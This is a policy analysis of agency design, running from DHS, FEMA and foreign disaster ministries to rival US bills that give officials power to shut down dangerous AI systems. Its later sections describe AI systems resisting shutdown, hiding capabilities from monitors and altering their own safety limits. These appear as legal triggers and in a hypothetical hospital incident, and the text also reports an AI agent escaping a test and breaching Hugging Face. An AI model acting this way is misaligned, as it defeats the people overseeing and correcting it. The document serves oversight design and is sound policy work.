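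They offer three pieces of evidence. The administration pressed for the largest possible department although some of its aides had identified security risks in the merger. Legislators and agency employees said at the time that the merger threatened the older duties. And the White House promised that the department would cost nothing extra, and even considered including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, which would have made little sense if security had been the only aim.

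This is good evidence that the White House knew about the danger and went ahead, but weaker evidence that it intended the damage. A president might promise a reorganization that costs nothing simply because voters like the idea. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast leave it to historians to decide how far Bush and his advisers planned the damage.

Most of the figures on whether the damage occurred concern the Coast Guard. Cuéllar (2007) reports in *Running Aground* that the hours its boats, ships and aircraft spent on marine life fell by a third, on marine safety by 43 percent and on environmental protection by 64 percent. The Coast Guard's spending on environmental protection fell from over $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005.

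Nearly all of the fall in hours must have come from the new security work that followed September 11, which the Coast Guard would have had to do in any department. The figures compare the year from April 2002 to March 2003 with the period before it, and the Coast Guard joined DHS only in March 2003. The number of safety and environmental rules it issued also began falling before the move. It fell from about 3.8 a year in the last six years of the Clinton administration to 2.6 in the two years before the move, and then to about 2 afterward.

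Figures for the whole department fit the theory better. By DHS's own count, the share of its resources going to work other than homeland security fell from 40 percent in 2003 to 10 percent in 2006, while its regular budget hardly grew. Relabeling existing work could explain part of the drop, but is unlikely to explain all of a drop this large.

An agency can also spend fewer hours on a mission without getting worse results. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2004) found that search and rescue hours had fallen 22 percent from their level before September 11 and drug interdiction hours 44 percent, while port security hours had risen more than twelvefold. Yet results in the programs it reviewed were generally stable or better, and nearly all met their targets for 2003. Cuéllar replies that some of the measures were poor. For example, the Coast Guard judged its protection of fisheries by how many of the boats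 it boarded were obeying the rules, which is weak evidence about boats it never boarded.

Both sides' arguments have some merit, but neither can isolate the effect of the merger. The Coast Guard's performance in Katrina, two and a half years after the move, suggests that it could still do rescue work well. More recently, GAO reports, department and Coast Guard leaders have described a "readiness crisis" after decades of neglect. That neglect may well have begun before DHS existed.

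Cuéllar identifies a weakness in how Congress tried to protect the agencies' older duties. The 2002 law that created DHS told the department to preserve them, but left the secretary free to shift the agencies' focus. The department got special offices for privacy and drug enforcement, but none for environmental and safety work. By contrast, Franklin Roosevelt's administration tried in the late 1930s to raise the standing of health work by moving the Public Health Service out of the Treasury, where health ranked near the bottom, and into a new agency that would give it higher priority.

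### Taking FEMA out of DHS

Emergency professionals have long disagreed about where FEMA belongs. In November 2008 the American branch of the International Association of Emergency Managers called for an independent FEMA with a Cabinet seat. A few months later eight organizations of first responders supported keeping it in DHS, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Support for Keeping FEMA in DHS Grows*.

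Skinner's 2009 review favored keeping FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security. He warned that removing it would cause "considerable upheaval" and said that leadership mattered more than structure, according to Government Executive's *Moving FEMA out of Homeland Security could pose risks* (2009). He also used the political scientist Donald Kettl's argument that FEMA was just as independent in 1992, when it failed after Hurricane Andrew, as it was during its success under James Lee Witt, which supporters of independence cite.

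Kettl's argument shows that independence isn't enough to make FEMA work, but a good director may still accomplish more without having to report to a department secretary.

Several of Skinner's other arguments were about timing and no longer apply. He thought the first year of Obama's presidency was a dangerous time to reorganize, that the 2006 reforms deserved a chance, and that large mergers take at least five to seven years to settle. DHS is now 23 years old, so the need for more time is no longer much of a reason against reorganizing. The cost of separating shared systems remains, and has perhaps grown.

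In March 2025 Representatives Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat who once ran Florida's emergency agency, and Byron Donalds, a Republican, introduced the *FEMA Independence Act of 2025* (H.R. 2308) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would make FEMA a Cabinet-level agency within a year and give it its own inspector general. Its director would report to the President and have up to four Senate-confirmed deputies. Donalds said that leaving FEMA where it was would lead to "more bureaucratic mishaps," according to the Washington Examiner's *FEMA's fork in the road*.

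The bill oddly requires the director to have five years of executive experience in the public sector and another five in the private sector. Even Craig Fugate, who spent his career in public service, might not have qualified, while a business executive who had spent five years in government and knew something about disasters could. The bill's provisions on the director don't set a fixed term or protect the director from being fired.

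H.R. 2308 would also send some antiterrorism grants back to DHS, according to a summary on the bill tracker Congress Docket. Skinner had warned against splitting grants this way, which he thought had caused duplication and waste before.

U.S. Senators Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Alex Padilla, a Democrat, wrote the Senate companion bill, the *FEMA Independence Act of 2025* (S. 1246). It was still in committee in June 2026, according to the tracker PolicySoup, and the House version hadn't advanced since its introduction.

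A broader bill, H.R. 4669, has advanced further. It would overhaul disaster aid and put FEMA under "the direct oversight of the President," in the words of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans (FEMA) Act of 2025* (2025). The committee approved it 57 to 3 in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan FEMA Bill Moves in House as Workforce Woes Grow* (2025). But it had not reached the House floor by July 2026, when the committee's leaders held a hearing to revive it and Fugate testified in support, according to Davidson's *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill* (2026). Any of these bills that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

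Representative Delia Ramirez wants to go further and break up DHS, turning its main components into separate bodies, according to DiMolfetta's *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving from idea to legislation* (2026).

The case for independence is stronger now than it was in 2009. In 2025, an independent FEMA would not have needed a secretary to sign its contracts, and no secretary could have reassigned its staff. It might also have escaped the 2026 DHS shutdown. It would still have had to deal with the President, who was responsible for the slow disaster declarations and whose budget office reviews agencies' requests.

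A narrower law might achieve much of the benefit of removing FEMA from DHS. Congress could leave FEMA in the department, let its head approve disaster spending without the secretary's signature, and forbid the department to reassign disaster staff without the head's consent. Whether this would work depends on how well legal limits on a department's control protect an agency inside it. The Energy Department has operated under such limits for a quarter of a century.

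### The nuclear weapons agency

In 1999, after a spy scandal at the Los Alamos laboratory, Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear warheads. It opened in March 2000 as a semi-autonomous agency inside the Energy Department. The energy secretary could direct its work, but the law barred the secretary's staff from giving orders to the agency's employees.

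Energy Secretary Bill Richardson opposed making the National Nuclear Security Administration a semi-autonomous agency within his department. When President Clinton signed the law creating it, he told Richardson to perform the administrator's duties himself, and other department officials took second posts in the agency. This practice, called dual-hatting, brought in the people Congress had tried to keep out. Congress banned it in 2000. That same year, John Gordon, an Air Force general and former deputy director of the CIA, became the agency's first confirmed administrator.

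In July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the agency's Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores much of the country's highly enriched uranium. Congress then asked a panel to examine how the government ran its nuclear weapons complex. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded the country's nuclear forces, led the panel.

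The 2014 report *A New Foundation for the Nuclear Enterprise* concluded that the reform had failed. The department's headquarters had kept its influence through rules on safety and security, while the NNSA had built up its own staff for the same subjects. Many people could stop a piece of work, and it was often unclear who could order it to proceed. The panel wanted to bring the agency back under a secretary who would take nuclear weapons seriously, rather than make it fully independent, because it thought the work needed a Cabinet member's weight. It also wanted the agency's head to serve for at least six years.

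Inexperienced leadership is an unlikely explanation, since most of the agency's heads had backgrounds in nuclear weapons, arms control or the military. The agency's special status also did not make their jobs secure. Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman forced out Linton Brooks in 2007 after security lapses, and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty resigned in 2020 after clashing with a later secretary.

The design is not to blame for all of the weapons complex's problems, since the complex had security lapses and cost overruns long before 2000. But it did add a second bureaucracy without removing the first. FEMA's legal protections are narrower and mostly forbid the secretary to take things away from the agency, so they are less likely to cause duplication.

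### Two weak offices at DHS

Cybersecurity at DHS began as a division several levels below the department's leaders. Its director reported to an assistant secretary, who reported to an under secretary. Amit Yoran, an engineer who had founded a computer security company and sold it to Symantec, took the job in September 2003. He had one duty and obvious expertise, but he resigned about a year later with a day's notice. Press reports said he was frustrated by his lack of authority.

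In May 2005 GAO found that DHS had not fully met any of its 13 main responsibilities for cybersecurity. In July Chertoff announced that he would raise the post to assistant secretary, but he didn't fill the new position until September 2006. In the meantime Andy Purdy, on loan from Carnegie Mellon University, ran the division.

Yoran's year is a clear example of a dedicated expert working without rank. It can't show how much rank would have helped, because the division was new and private companies owned most of the networks it was supposed to protect. Even a cabinet secretary would have struggled to make those companies spend money on security. Congress settled the question of rank in 2018 by creating CISA, whose director reports to the secretary of homeland security. CISA may one day hold emergency powers over AI.

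The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office had a different weakness, in that its staff came from different professions and had not chosen to work together. The department formed it in December 2017 from an office that developed nuclear detectors and most of a health office, and Congress authorized it a year later. In federal surveys, its staff's morale was among the lowest in DHS.

The office also inherited BioWatch, a network of air samplers that can take more than a day to detect a biological attack. It tried to develop a faster replacement, but GAO reported in 2021 that the technology faced serious problems. Earlier offices had also failed to solve these problems, so the merger probably didn't cause them. DHS moved the medical staff out again in 2022. Congress had authorized the office for only five years, and after 2023 it depended on short extensions. The administration's budget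 for fiscal year 2026 proposed closing it and dividing its work among other parts of the department. DHS had David Richardson run both this office and FEMA, which suggests that the department's leaders didn't regard either as a full-time job.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea tried giving safety its own ministry after the ferry *Sewol* sank in April 2014. The rescue was badly confused, and 304 people died, most of them high school students. That November, President Park Geun-hye's government opened the Ministry of Public Safety and Security, which combined the coast guard, the fire service and the interior ministry's safety staff. The retired admiral who led it had high rank and a single, though broad, field of responsibility.

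The ministry's best-known failure came in September 2016, when the strongest earthquake in the country's modern records struck near Gyeongju. The ministry's website crashed, and its text alerts arrived several minutes late. The weather agency detected earthquakes but had to pass the information to the ministry, which sent the alerts. The government responded by letting the weather agency send earthquake alerts directly.

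President Moon Jae-in dissolved the ministry in July 2017, less than three years after it opened. The coast guard and the fire service became separate agencies again, and the rest returned to the interior ministry. Moon was also undoing the work of a president who had been removed from office, so the dissolution isn't strong proof that the ministry had failed. Disasters also happened under the new arrangement. In 2022 a crowd crush in Seoul's Itaewon district killed 159 people, and parliament impeached the interior minister, a former judge, over the government's response. The Constitutional Court restored him to office.

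In Japan, a small unit in the Cabinet Office has coordinated disaster policy, with much of its staff on loan from other ministries. They typically return after about two years, taking their experience with them. After an earthquake devastated the Noto peninsula on New Year's Day 2024, Shigeru Ishiba promised a dedicated disaster management agency, and his successor as prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, kept the plan. The government scheduled the agency to open in the fiscal year that began in April 2026.

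Under the plan, the prime minister formally heads the agency and a dedicated minister runs it. The minister can make recommendations that other ministries must respect, but can't give them orders. A larger permanent staff should fix the loss of experience if the agency trains its own people instead of borrowing more. The power to recommend may be enough for planning in quiet years, but in the first hours of a disaster the agency would depend on the prime minister to back it up.

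### Rank, staff and lines of command

Three weaknesses recur in these cases, but not equally often.

| | Low rank | Borrowed or inherited staff | Unclear lines of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons agency | No | At first, through dual-hatting | Yes |
| DHS cyber division, 2003–2006 | Yes | Yes, including its acting head | Partly |
| DHS weapons of mass destruction office | Yes | Yes | Partly |
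| South Korea's safety ministry | No | Yes | Yes, for earthquake alerts |
| Japan's Cabinet Office unit | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Low rank is the easiest weakness to fix and possibly the least important, since the Korean ministry and the nuclear agency had trouble even though neither had low rank. Unclear lines of authority are harder to fix because legislators often create them deliberately. They want an agency to be separate from its department but the secretary to answer for it.

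Inherited staff can work well if their agency is transferred intact. The Coast Guard moved into DHS with its own officers, training, boats and chain of command, so it did not depend on the new department for rescue expertise. FEMA also brought its own staff, but DHS soon began to break the agency up.

These are also cases that people remember because something went wrong. Many specialist agencies inside large departments attract little attention, and a fair count would include them. The comparison can suggest what to avoid, but it can't show how often an agency with low rank or borrowed staff fails.

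## Who would hold emergency powers over AI in the United States

No American official has a power specifically meant for shutting down a dangerous AI system. When the Commerce Department wanted to stop two of Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, it had to use export law. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Representative Lieu thought this awkward and wants to give the Department of Homeland Security a specific shutdown power. For now, the closest existing power belongs to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department's other responsibilities include the census and the weather service.

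### Who leads the work now

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary reviews of advanced AI models and divided work among the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and CISA. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), CISA consults the White House budget office and issues binding directives that prioritize the defense of federal information systems, expand the use of defensive AI tools and help agencies get them. The order also requires a clearinghouse on AI cybersecurity, which companies may join. These tasks could make government networks harder to attack, but they don't let CISA order a company to switch off its model.

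CISA has had no permanent director since Jen Easterly left in January 2025. Madhu Gottumukkala, who joined as deputy director that May, led the agency until February 2026, when DHS moved him to another job, according to ExecutiveGov's *Palantir CISO Michael LoSapio Nominated to Lead CISA*. Nick Andersen has been acting director since then. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in April after waiting more than a year for Senate confirmation. In November, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's chief information security officer.

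Andersen is a cybersecurity expert who had helped run the Energy Department's cybersecurity office and been Vermont's chief information security officer, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Names Nick Andersen Acting Director*. The Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee said he would gladly support Andersen's nomination, and the committee's senior Democrat also praised him. But the White House had been looking for someone prominent, such as an executive from a well-known technology company, Starks (2026) reports in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* Andersen's 210 days as acting director were running out, so officials were considering making him the "senior official performing the duties of" the director, an arrangement DHS had used at FEMA.

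LoSapio has been an engineer for two decades but has little management experience and seems never to have worked in government (TechCentral.ie, *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort*). He clearly knows cybersecurity, but it is less clear that he has the five years' experience of bringing government and companies together that the law requires. At his hearing he said that he didn't consider the January 6, 2021, riot at the Capitol an attack. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned holds, which can delay a vote (DiMolfetta 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). Senator Richard Blumenthal said LoSapio's answers showed a lack of independence from the White House (CyberScoop).

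Independence matters a great deal in this job, even if that objection may sound purely partisan. Trump fired CISA's first director, Chris Krebs, after Krebs publicized a statement by election officials that the 2020 election was secure, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead an agency protecting US elections*. Any later director who has unwelcome news about an AI system will presumably remember this. Access to the President is also a problem. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity specialist at a Washington think tank, told Starks that the White House did not want even to mention CISA to the President. He also thought a confirmed director would help the agency compete for its priorities at the White House.

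CISA might struggle to take on AI emergencies even under an ideal director. It has already lost much of its staff, and the administration's 2027 budget would eliminate about 867 more positions, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. LoSapio told senators he would look for gaps before deciding whether to ask for more money.

Much of the government's expertise on advanced AI is in the Commerce Department, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Its scientists test unreleased models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Among other things, they check whether a model could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon.

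CAISI had three heads in 2026. The first, Collin Burns, lost the job after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced Burns in April and resigned in July. A Commerce official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting head while remaining director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a job he had only just started (NIST, 2026).

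Burns's removal points to a problem that emergency management mostly doesn't have. Many of the people who know advanced AI models best learned about them at the few companies that build them. A president who rules these people out loses their expertise, but appointing them may produce a regulator with friends in the industry, or with shares in it, which conflict-of-interest rules can address.

By October CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the White House was taking more control of it. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three of the center's senior officials would move there and answer to two presidential aides, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both aides to help manage the center. A White House official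 attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce and wanted the center's leaders closer to where decisions were made. The move would give the experts better access, but the aides they answered to might not stay long. In November the Pentagon's chief information officer replaced Cairncross, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*.

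Also in October, Trump made Jay Clayton his AI "czar," responsible for coordinating federal efforts to keep the country ahead in the technology. Clayton was already Director of National Intelligence, a post that combines two full-time jobs.

DHS hasn't always had a full-time AI chief either. Under President Biden, Eric Hysen was both its chief information officer and its chief AI officer. Combining the jobs made sense for supervising the department's own use of AI, since both involve buying and running software, but it would work poorly in an AI emergency, when the department's computer systems might also need his attention.

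### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the House on July 23, 2026. The bill would add a section to the part of the Homeland Security Act that governs CISA.

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at market cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate these systems, offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. DHS would have 90 days to write the rules.

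The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order once a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
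- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions without permission.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior in a controlled setting) or other structured testing. The order must be proportionate to the incident and could range from suspending particular accounts to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which DHS would then check.

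| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Company reports an incident to DHS | 15 days after learning of it |
| Secretary decides whether a covered incident has occurred | None |
| Company asks the secretary to reconsider an order | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary answers | 5 days, after which silence counts as a refusal |
| Company asks the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order | 60 days after the order |

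An order stays in force while the secretary reconsiders it, and the bill sets no expiration date for it. Fifteen days is a long time to wait for a report about a system that is resisting shutdown. DHS could act sooner if it learned of the incident another way, but it would probably depend on the company for most of the facts.

Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, $20 million is about 15 times what it earns from AI in a day. For one that earns $50 billion a year from AI, it is about a seventh of a day's AI revenue, which a company in close competition might be willing to pay. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to go to court.

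The triggers are too strict because DHS could not order a shutdown to prevent a likely disaster, however good the evidence, unless one of the four events had already happened. They are also too loose, since only one of the four requires any minimum harm, so a model that hid a trivial mistake from its monitoring software would qualify. The proportionality requirement should prevent the worst overreactions, but somebody would still have to judge whether a model had concealed an intention, which is technically hard even for the people who built it.

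Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to two recent events, but the bill probably wouldn't have covered either. In the first, an AI agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside an internal OpenAI test that used an unreleased model. DHS could argue that the test ended when the agent escaped its controlled environment, but OpenAI could argue that it didn't. The second event was the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic, which Lieu's office attributes to the advanced hacking capabilities of the company's models. Under the bill, a dangerous capability is a covered incident only if the model hides it.

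### Who would decide under the bill

Under the bill, the secretary determines whether an incident has occurred, "acting through the Director" of CISA and consulting the secretary of commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If one has, the secretary "may order" the company to act. The most natural reading is that CISA's director prepares the finding and the secretary makes the decision. The director couldn't issue an order alone. It is less clear whether the secretary could overrule a director who found no incident, though a president who wanted an order could replace the director.

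In December 2026, this would mean that Andersen prepared the case, consulted Lutnick and Clayton, and took it to Secretary Markwayne Mullin. Mullin and Lutnick run large departments, and Clayton has two posts. Of the four, only Andersen has a job narrow enough to give AI much of his time, but he also has to defend the federal government's networks. A serious AI incident might well involve a cyberattack, and he would then have to handle both duties at once.

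The vacancy at CISA could also cause legal trouble. If nobody was lawfully acting as director, the secretary might have to perform the director's role personally, and the process would lose its only expert. If DHS used the "performing the duties" title, a company could argue that only the director could make the finding and that the order was therefore void. Whether a court would agree is hard to predict, but a company facing a shutdown would have a strong incentive to make the argument.

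The bill creates no AI office, doesn't require anyone to know about AI, and leaves the qualifications for CISA's director unchanged. With a shrinking staff, CISA would have to write technical rules in 90 days and then judge the behavior of the most advanced AI systems in the world. The bill doesn't mention CAISI, which already tests these systems, so CAISI's knowledge would be included only if the secretary of commerce chose to share it during the consultation. One defense of this approach is that a short bill can pass quickly and DHS can organize itself afterwards.

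### The FRONTIER Act and the Commerce Department

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would give the emergency power to the secretary of commerce. Their *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925), also before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

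Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act before an incident and could restrict a company's internal use of a model as well as its sale. The act therefore covers dangerous models that are still in testing, the case that the AI Kill Switch Act handles worst. But the FRONTIER Act's threshold for harm is much higher, so it might not cover a model that deceives its monitors without threatening a catastrophe.

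The orders come in two stages. The secretary can issue a provisional order on only a preliminary determination, and can skip advance notice if the danger is too close. The order lapses after 45 days at most. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, where the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The secretary has 30 days to decide. If both sides use all their time, the secretary has only five days left to issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding.

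Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A company could lose the use of a model for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. The *AI Kill Switch Act* lets companies go to court at once, but its orders have no end date. The FRONTIER Act's time limits seem the better safeguard against a secretary who acts hastily or out of spite, because an order lapses unless somebody can justify it again. Defying an order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day and, for willful violations, up to 10 years in prison, which a rich company's executives would probably fear more than the fine.

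The bill also creates an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license private organizations to check the largest developers. A licensed organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The under secretary would have a narrow job, but the emergency power would belong to the secretary, who could issue a provisional order before anyone had prepared a technical assessment.

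The bill creates the under secretary in a single sentence among its definitions. The secretary can appoint anyone, without Senate confirmation or any required background. Skipping confirmation could help avoid a long vacancy like the one at CISA, but the secretary could appoint a loyal generalist as easily as an expert.

An earlier draft relied on CAISI, which it would have established in law under a director appointed by the secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Separately, the House Science Committee's amended version of H.R. 9363 (2026) would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. Writing the center into law would make it harder for an administration to abolish, but wouldn't by itself stop the director from changing every three months.

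### A specialist who decides, or one who advises

In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). It would have given the decision to a specialist, the head of a new Commerce Department office that would review advanced models before release. The head, an under secretary confirmed by the Senate, would have needed "experience and expertise in national security" but not in AI. The staff would have had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, and the under secretary could have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules.

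Under the bill, the under secretary could forbid a company to release a model that posed a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk. Each review could take 90 days. The company could then appeal to the secretary, who had another 90 days to confirm or change the decision. This division of work is plausible because the expert judges first and the generalist corrects mistakes. But it suits a product that hasn't been released, and 90 days would be far too long for one already doing harm. The bill also required at least eight agencies to lend the office staff for a year or more. That would have brought in knowledge quickly, but the office might have lost it just as quickly when the loans ended. The bill died when that Congress ended two weeks later.

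Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, introduced a bill on October 9, 2026, that would create a White House office for AI and emerging technology threats, according to MeriTalk. Its head, a Senate-confirmed representative with a seat in the Cabinet, would be the President's principal adviser on the subject, coordinate policy across agencies and testify regularly before Congress. Five deputies would also need Senate confirmation.

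| Proposal | Who decides in an emergency | Undivided duty | Required expertise | Statutory authority | Access to the President |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS secretary, through CISA's director | No for the secretary; the director runs one agency | None in AI | Orders up to a full shutdown, after an incident | The secretary's |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | No for the secretary; yes for the under secretary | None stated for the under secretary | Orders to suspend or restrict a model, before any harm | The secretary's |
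| Romney's 2024 bill | Under secretary, with appeal to the Commerce secretary | Yes | National security for the head, AI among the staff | Can block a model's release | Through the secretary |
| Barrett's bill | Nobody new; the representative advises | Yes, with emerging technology | None reported | Coordination | Cabinet seat and title of principal adviser |

Barrett modeled the office on that of the Director of National Intelligence, which is discouraging because the director has weak powers over the other agencies. An adviser with a Cabinet seat might get a president to act sooner, but could only recommend a shutdown, which another official would have to order. The under secretary in Romney's bill, by contrast, could block a release without anyone else's approval, but would have to go through the secretary of commerce to reach the President.

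### The bills in Congress

In late November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast. If that fails, he will be better placed to try again, because House Democrats take control in January and have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. He is also writing a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

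The dispute over the FRONTIER Act has mostly been about its limits on state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers, such as incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one, but the text of the new bill hadn't appeared a week later. Lieu also opposes barring states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. There has been much less debate about which official should be able to shut down a model, although the two bills differ on this.

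The two bills would conflict if Congress passed both as written. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict an advanced model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to that procedure, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't. DHS could perhaps still act against a model that had concealed something harmless. But if the model threatened a catastrophe, the company could argue in court that only the secretary of commerce had the power to stop the model.

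## Designing an AI safety office inside Homeland Security

Both House bills would give the power to stop an AI system to a cabinet secretary, and neither requires the secretary's advisers to know anything about AI. Congress could address this by creating an AI safety office inside DHS. The power to issue orders could then work in at least three ways:

- Advisory office: the head of the new office, who has no other job, investigates and makes a recommendation. The secretary decides.
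- Deciding head: the head of the new office issues the order, and the secretary can reverse it.
- CISA route: there is no new office. The secretary decides through the director of CISA, who also protects federal networks and infrastructure.

The AI Kill Switch Act uses the CISA route. The advisory office and the deciding head are hypothetical designs.

### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose a hospital chain uses a company's AI agent to maintain its software. One night an operator tells the agent to shut down, but the agent blocks the instruction and keeps changing files. The company notices immediately, and six hours later hospital staff call DHS.

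The rest of the timetable depends on assumptions about how long people take:

- Specialists need 8 hours to confirm what happened. CISA needs another 6 to borrow suitable people from the Commerce Department.
- Consulting the secretary of commerce and the Director of National Intelligence takes 2 hours.
- The head of the new office decides in 1 hour. The secretary takes 6, because of other work and because somebody has to explain the problem from the beginning.
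- CISA's director is also helping the hospital protect its network, and takes 3 hours to send the case to the secretary.
- The company takes 2 hours to comply. In June 2026 Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down a model, according to a news report that Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, cites.

The deadlines for petitions and reports come from the AI Kill Switch Act, and the table applies them to all three designs.

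| Event (hours after the agent blocks the shutdown) | Advisory office | Deciding head | CISA route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital alerts DHS | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Specialists confirm the incident | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Consultation ends | 16 | 16 | 22 |
| DHS issues the order | 22 | 17 | 31 |
| Company stops the model | 24 | 19 | 33 |
| Company's last chance to petition | 70 | 65 | 79 |
| Latest answer to a petition | 190 | 185 | 199 |
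| Company's own report due | 360 | 360 | 360 |

A head with the authority to decide stops the AI model 14 hours sooner than officials using the CISA route. Six of those hours are due to CISA's shortage of AI specialists, which Congress could fix without changing who decides. The other eight are due to sending the decision through two busy officials.

The most doubtful assumption is that the secretary takes only six hours. Secretary Chertoff signed his Katrina memo about 36 hours after landfall. If a secretary took 36 hours over the AI incident, the order would come at hour 52 with an advisory office and at hour 61 through CISA, while a head with the authority to decide would still issue it at hour 17.

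A secretary might also dismiss a correct warning because, as Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, some dangerous abilities, such as skill at AI research, may not sound dangerous to a senior official without the right background. They also worry that a junior official who hears of a threat may not know whom to tell. That problem remains, since President Trump's June 2026 executive order gives AI security tasks to five officials without naming a lead, according to Perez.

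These differences are small compared with the reporting deadline. If the hospital hadn't called and the company had used its full 15 days, DHS would have learned of the incident at hour 360. The model would have stopped at hour 373 with a deciding head, 378 with an advisory office and 387 through CISA, so changing who decides would have changed the total by less than 4 percent. Cutting the reporting deadline to one day could save up to 336 hours, 24 times the largest saving from changing who decides. If the hospital did call, the company could petition against the order and get an answer about a week before its own report was due.

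Other delays don't depend on any official. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. DHS can't order a company to stop its model until it knows which company is responsible.

An order may also fail to stop everything. Perez lists six places where somebody could interrupt an AI agent: the model, its connections to other software, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. The AI Kill Switch Act's measures don't cover the servers, processors or power. In the hospital example, stopping the model would prevent new instructions, but instructions the agent had already sent could still change files.

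### Correcting a mistaken order

Petitions don't delay the shutdown, but they affect how long a mistaken one lasts. A company that earns $50 billion a year from AI would lose about $137 million in revenue for each day of a complete shutdown. If it petitioned at once and DHS took the full five days to answer, a mistaken order would cost it about $685 million, in addition to its customers' losses.

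The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has the secretary answer the petition "acting through the Director" of CISA, so the two officials would review their own decision. If the head of an AI office had issued the order, the secretary could review it without having to admit a personal mistake. This may be a better argument for letting the head decide than the few hours it would save.

The secretary should probably have to answer such a petition within a day. An order could also lapse after seven days unless the secretary confirmed it in writing. A busy secretary then couldn't delay an urgent order, but the head couldn't keep a company shut down indefinitely without the secretary's support.

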